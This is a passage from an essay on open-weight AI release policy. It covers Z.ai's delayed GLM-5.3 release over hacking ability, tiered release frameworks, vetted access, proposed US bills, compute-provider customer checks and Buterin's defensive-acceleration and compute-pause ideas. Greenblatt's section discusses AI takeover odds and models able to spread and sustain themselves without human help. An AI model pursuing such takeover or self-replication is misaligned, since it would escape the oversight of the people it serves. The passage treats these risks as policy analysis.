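Delay also concentrates power, because during the buffer the developer and the partners it selects have abilities that nobody else has. This is tolerable for a few months if the partners are many and varied. But if the developer always has a stronger model in reserve, the favoured group stays ahead permanently.

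### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Z.ai announced its open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become so good at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners could use the model under controlled conditions for two weeks while Z.ai tested it and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

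Z.ai states in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, the model scored 84.5%, slightly above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, more than twice its predecessor's 24.4% but below the two closed models, which scored over 76%.

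*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models. The article also suggests that the alarm about open models may be exaggerated. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 couldn't achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models managed it on 20 on average. But K3 scored only 32.2% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, so its failure is weak evidence about what GLM-5.3 can do.

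Two weeks is long enough to test a model and correct some of its mistakes, but far too short to repair the world's software. Even after Project Glasswing gave defenders almost seven months, volunteers had fixed only about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Cornelißen notes that outsiders can't judge what Z.ai achieved with the delay. An attacker could also remove any refusals Z.ai added, and the company acknowledged that it can't control how people modify or use the published weights.

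How Z.ai made the model is a bigger problem for the idea of a buffer than the short delay is. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and all its gains came from further training. Another organisation with enough compute and suitable practice tasks might have achieved something similar without waiting for Z.ai. Toner had warned that a new technique could suddenly make models that people already have much better at hacking.

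Whether a lag of several months is long enough depends on the kind of attack:

- *Cyberattacks.* It can be enough for companies that control their own updates, but not for many volunteer projects or for hospitals with old equipment.
- *Biological attacks.* It is too short for most of the important defences, such as screening rules and better air in public buildings.
- *Chemical attacks.* Delay matters less, because controls on materials already exist and limit the size of an attack.

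Toner thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI warned in early 2025 that its models were close to helping beginners make them. By December 2026, the American screening rule still hadn't taken full effect. Governments had more warning than the lag between models suggests, but they acted slowly.

### Release by tested capability

Instead of delaying every model, a developer could publish the safe ones at once and withhold the dangerous ones. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai is one of the most detailed attempts to say how. Tse and colleagues judge each release on four dimensions:

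- *Deployment environment* is where and under what rules people will use the model. After publication, that could be anywhere.
- *Threat source* is whoever or whatever could cause harm, from ordinary users with published tricks to teams as well equipped as the developer.
- *Enabling capability* is what the model can do. For an open-weight model, testers should measure this after retraining it for harm, as a skilled attacker would.
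- *Societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

The first three factors determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of that risk society can absorb. A model in the *green zone* is safe enough to publish. A model in the *yellow zone* needs restrictions, such as access for vetted researchers only or a release in stages. If a model is in the *red zone*, the developer suspends its release. Since publishing weights removes filters and monitoring, an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

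Including resilience is sensible, because better defences could make a model safe to publish later. But published weights reach every country at once, and some countries are less resilient than others. A contagious disease that starts in a poorly prepared country can spread to a well-prepared one, so for biological risks the developer should consider the weakest country's defences rather than those of its own country.

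The framework also relies on a "holistic judgment" and gives no formula for combining the dimensions, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones. Three of its eight contributors work for Z.ai, and it presents the release of GLM-5.3 as a good example, so the company has in effect approved its own decision.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that most models remain open, but that only approved researchers be able to download the riskier ones. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already vet their users in a similar way. Other people could experiment in a *sandbox*, a protected environment where they use the model without getting the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

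If 500 vetted institutions each download a copy of the weights, and each has an independent 0.5% chance per year of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. A sandbox avoids this added risk by keeping the weights in one place, but its owner can then watch the researchers or shut them out.

All these schemes need someone to do the testing and someone to enforce the result. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei argued that regulators should rely on testing to show whether open models are riskier, rather than decide this in advance. He also mentioned *modular training*, which could keep dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model that the developer removes before release. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have so far shown this separation only in small models.

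Several American proposals would make testing compulsory. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI asked Congress in September 2026 for independent assessment and for tests that a model must pass before deployment. Senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). After Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, The Business Times reported in *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* that the Trump administration had so far rejected calls for more oversight.

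A government that can block models could use this power against a critic or against a competitor of its friends. Anthropic's draft limits this danger by requiring the Department of Commerce to persuade a federal judge, and by allowing a block only if the model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

According to Baker Botts, the rules would apply only to developers of very large models who have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. This spares universities and small firms. But Kembery cited an estimate that if a model costs $1 billion to train today, an equally capable one would cost about $1 million in five years, and a company far below both limits could then build it.

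### Greenblatt's weighing of deaths against benefits

Tests can show what a model can do, but someone still has to decide how much danger is acceptable. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that releasing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 more people a year, on average, than keeping those models closed behind good safeguards.

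Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a huge disaster. Greenblatt put COVID-19's true death toll at about 30 million, so raising the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. His estimate is higher because he thought public weights would raise the chance by somewhat more than that, and because even worse pandemics are possible. He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, putting the yearly damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion, and doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of public weights were that large.

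Even so, Greenblatt concluded that publishing these models would probably do more good than harm. Researchers outside the big companies could use the weights to study how to keep AI under control, and the public would learn sooner what AI can do. He thought there was about a 30% chance that AI would eventually take over from humans. He expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, through takeover and other causes.

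With a world population of eight billion, 20% is 1.6 billion expected deaths. If public weights reduced that number by one part in 16,000, they would save 100,000 lives, as many as the extra biological risk would kill in a year. Someone who expects AI to kill only 1% of humanity would need a reduction of one part in 800. Both reductions are so small that the answer depends mostly on whether public weights make a takeover more or less likely.

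Nobody has measured that effect, and it could be positive or negative. Greenblatt acknowledged that public weights could also help people outside the big companies build more powerful AI. One commenter pointed out that safety researchers had barely used the large DeepSeek models, working mostly with much smaller ones. If that continued, developers could publish small models and get most of the benefit with less danger. Greenblatt expected researchers to use larger models as their tools improved. He also said the case for public weights would be much weaker if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

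His estimate of the harm is also uncertain, because it depends on how many fairly competent people want to start a pandemic and whether the model helps them. The Active Site trial later found that models from mid-2025 gave beginners little or no measurable help with the core laboratory tasks. Publishing models of that quality would therefore probably have killed fewer people than he estimated, but stronger models could kill as many or more.

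Greenblatt did not campaign for release. He thought a company that published such a model would be acting aggressively unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision. He wanted any company that published one to filter virology out of the training data and support better DNA screening. He would probably oppose publishing a model that made AI research about 1.5 times as fast, could spread and sustain itself without human help, or greatly sped up the design of new biological weapons.

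### When another country's developer publishes

A national rule on releases fails if a developer in another country publishes an equally capable model. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models come from China. If Congress had required American companies to pass a test before publishing weights, the requirement would not have delayed Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

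The same problem already exists between companies. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Özcan and colleagues point out that, at about the same time, DeepSeek published an update of its R1 model that did better than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. R1 may still have been less useful for making weapons, because the benchmarks didn't measure that danger and nobody had applied the same test for it to both models.

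Governments can still forbid domestic companies to host or use a foreign model. This could reduce accidents and dependence on a foreign supplier, but an attacker can download the weights anyway. A national rule helps more when the country's own developers are ahead, because it can then delay the first publication of a new capability until a foreign developer catches up.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because China's government would also suffer in a pandemic. American and Chinese experts have met since 2019 in a dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua University, and have written essays on whether their countries could cooperate against misuse of AI by non-state groups. According to Tse and colleagues, Chinese standards officials also want developers and open-source communities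 to agree on clearer rules about risks and prohibited uses.

Governments share an interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists, but have much less interest in limiting their own power. An agreement between the United States and China is therefore more likely to reduce mass harm than to reduce domination. If only those two countries could enforce it, the arrangement would begin to resemble the monopoly in the LessWrong essay.

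### Checks by the companies that rent out compute

Once weights are public, the developer no longer controls who uses them, but most people who want to run a large model still have to rent hardware. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the US government make cloud companies check who their AI customers are, much as banks have to. It focused mainly on customers who develop frontier models.

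*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests four jobs for compute providers: protecting AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and acting against those who break the rules. A provider can estimate how much compute a customer uses, and whether the customer is training a large model or only running one, without reading anyone's data. The estimates use non-confidential information that providers mostly already have.

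This works much better against domination than against terrorism. A company training a frontier model uses an enormous amount of compute, which is hard to hide from the provider. An attacker who rents 32 accelerators for a week looks like any small business, so the provider would have no obvious reason to be suspicious. Checking identities could still discourage some attackers and help the police after an attack.

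In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed identity checks for cloud customers, but only foreign ones. The rule was still not final in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). It would not have covered an attacker inside the United States or someone who bought hardware.

Hosts are competing to know less about their customers. Akamai advertises that its service for open-weight models stores no prompts or answers. CoreWeave, a large provider of AI computing, is introducing a system in which customers hold their own encryption keys and decide when CoreWeave's staff may have access. It also plans to protect data during processing. This privacy is useful to hospitals and newspapers, but it protects attackers equally well.

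Resale makes checks even harder. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* explains that many start-ups rent AI chips from cloud companies and then sell access to models. The owner of the chips may know the start-up but not its customers, so a rule would have to cover every company in the chain.

Z.ai has tried to check hosts through its licence for GLM-5.3. According to Cornelißen, a company that sells access to the model must pass a safety review by Z.ai before any commercial use if the company and its affiliates earn more than $10 billion in 12 months. This covers the largest cloud companies, which already have security staff and reputations to protect. A small host doesn't need a review, even if it has no monitoring.

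Having hosts check their customers would also give more power to the companies that supporters of open weights worry about. The five largest owners hold about 71% of the world's AI compute. If they must judge who is a suitable customer, they can turn away a competitor, or a government can press them to turn away a critic. Clear legal grounds for refusal and a right of appeal would reduce this danger, as long as the courts remained independent.

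### Buterin's plan to spread defences first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to make attacks harder without creating a powerful guardian. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect better than they destroy and choosing ones that don't require a central authority. Examples include cleaner indoor air, vaccines with openly published designs, and software that a computer can prove to be free of certain flaws.

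Buterin thinks the two aims support each other. People don't need a strong ruler to keep them safe when defence is easy, but when attack is easy they live in constant danger until someone offers protection and takes permanent control. He therefore also criticises people who want to spread AI widely but pay too little attention to defence.

He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Pocket devices detect the new virus in the air a day after scientists sequence it, and any modern hospital can make a vaccine within weeks. Air filters have already slowed the spread so much that the outbreak ends when 60% of people wear masks after a warning and stay home if they test positive. The detectors are speculative, but the rest is reasonable. In the earlier example outbreak, clean air and masks together were also enough to make infections fall.

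The plan answers both questions well if the defences exist, since nobody would have to control AI and few attacks would succeed. The LessWrong essay rejects it because a single weapon that favours attackers over defenders would be enough to defeat it. Buterin was more impressed by the objection that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, people can't build all these defences before it arrives, and so must also slow down the dangerous technology.

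His first answer is legal liability, which would make people pay for the harm they cause with AI. He would start with users and add the companies that build or host models, since a user may be anonymous or poor. He also suggests holding the owners of hacked equipment responsible so that they have a reason to secure it. Liability could make hosts and laboratories more careful, but it won't deter someone who expects to die in the attack, and no court could collect the cost of a pandemic.

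If liability were not enough, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all signed a permission each week. The permission would apply to every chip or none, so the bodies couldn't favour one country. Home computers would be exempt.

This design is harder to abuse than an ordinary licensing system, because its owners could stop everyone but could not favor one developer over the others. But any one of the three bodies could halt industrial AI everywhere by refusing to sign, and a state that had secretly made chips without the lock would gain a huge advantage during a pause. A pause would do more to prevent domination by a company with a million accelerators than to stop an attacker with a small model on a home computer.

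Buterin calls both measures temporary, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. Defences would have to be ready by then, and many of them are hard to sell because they also protect people who don't pay. Clean air in a school, for example, protects every child there, whether or not their parents contributed. He has designed ways to fund such projects without a central planner, including one in which people compare a small sample of projects and AI models extend their judgments to the rest. But refitting a country's schools costs far more than experiments with these methods have raised, so this decentralised plan would probably still depend on government money.
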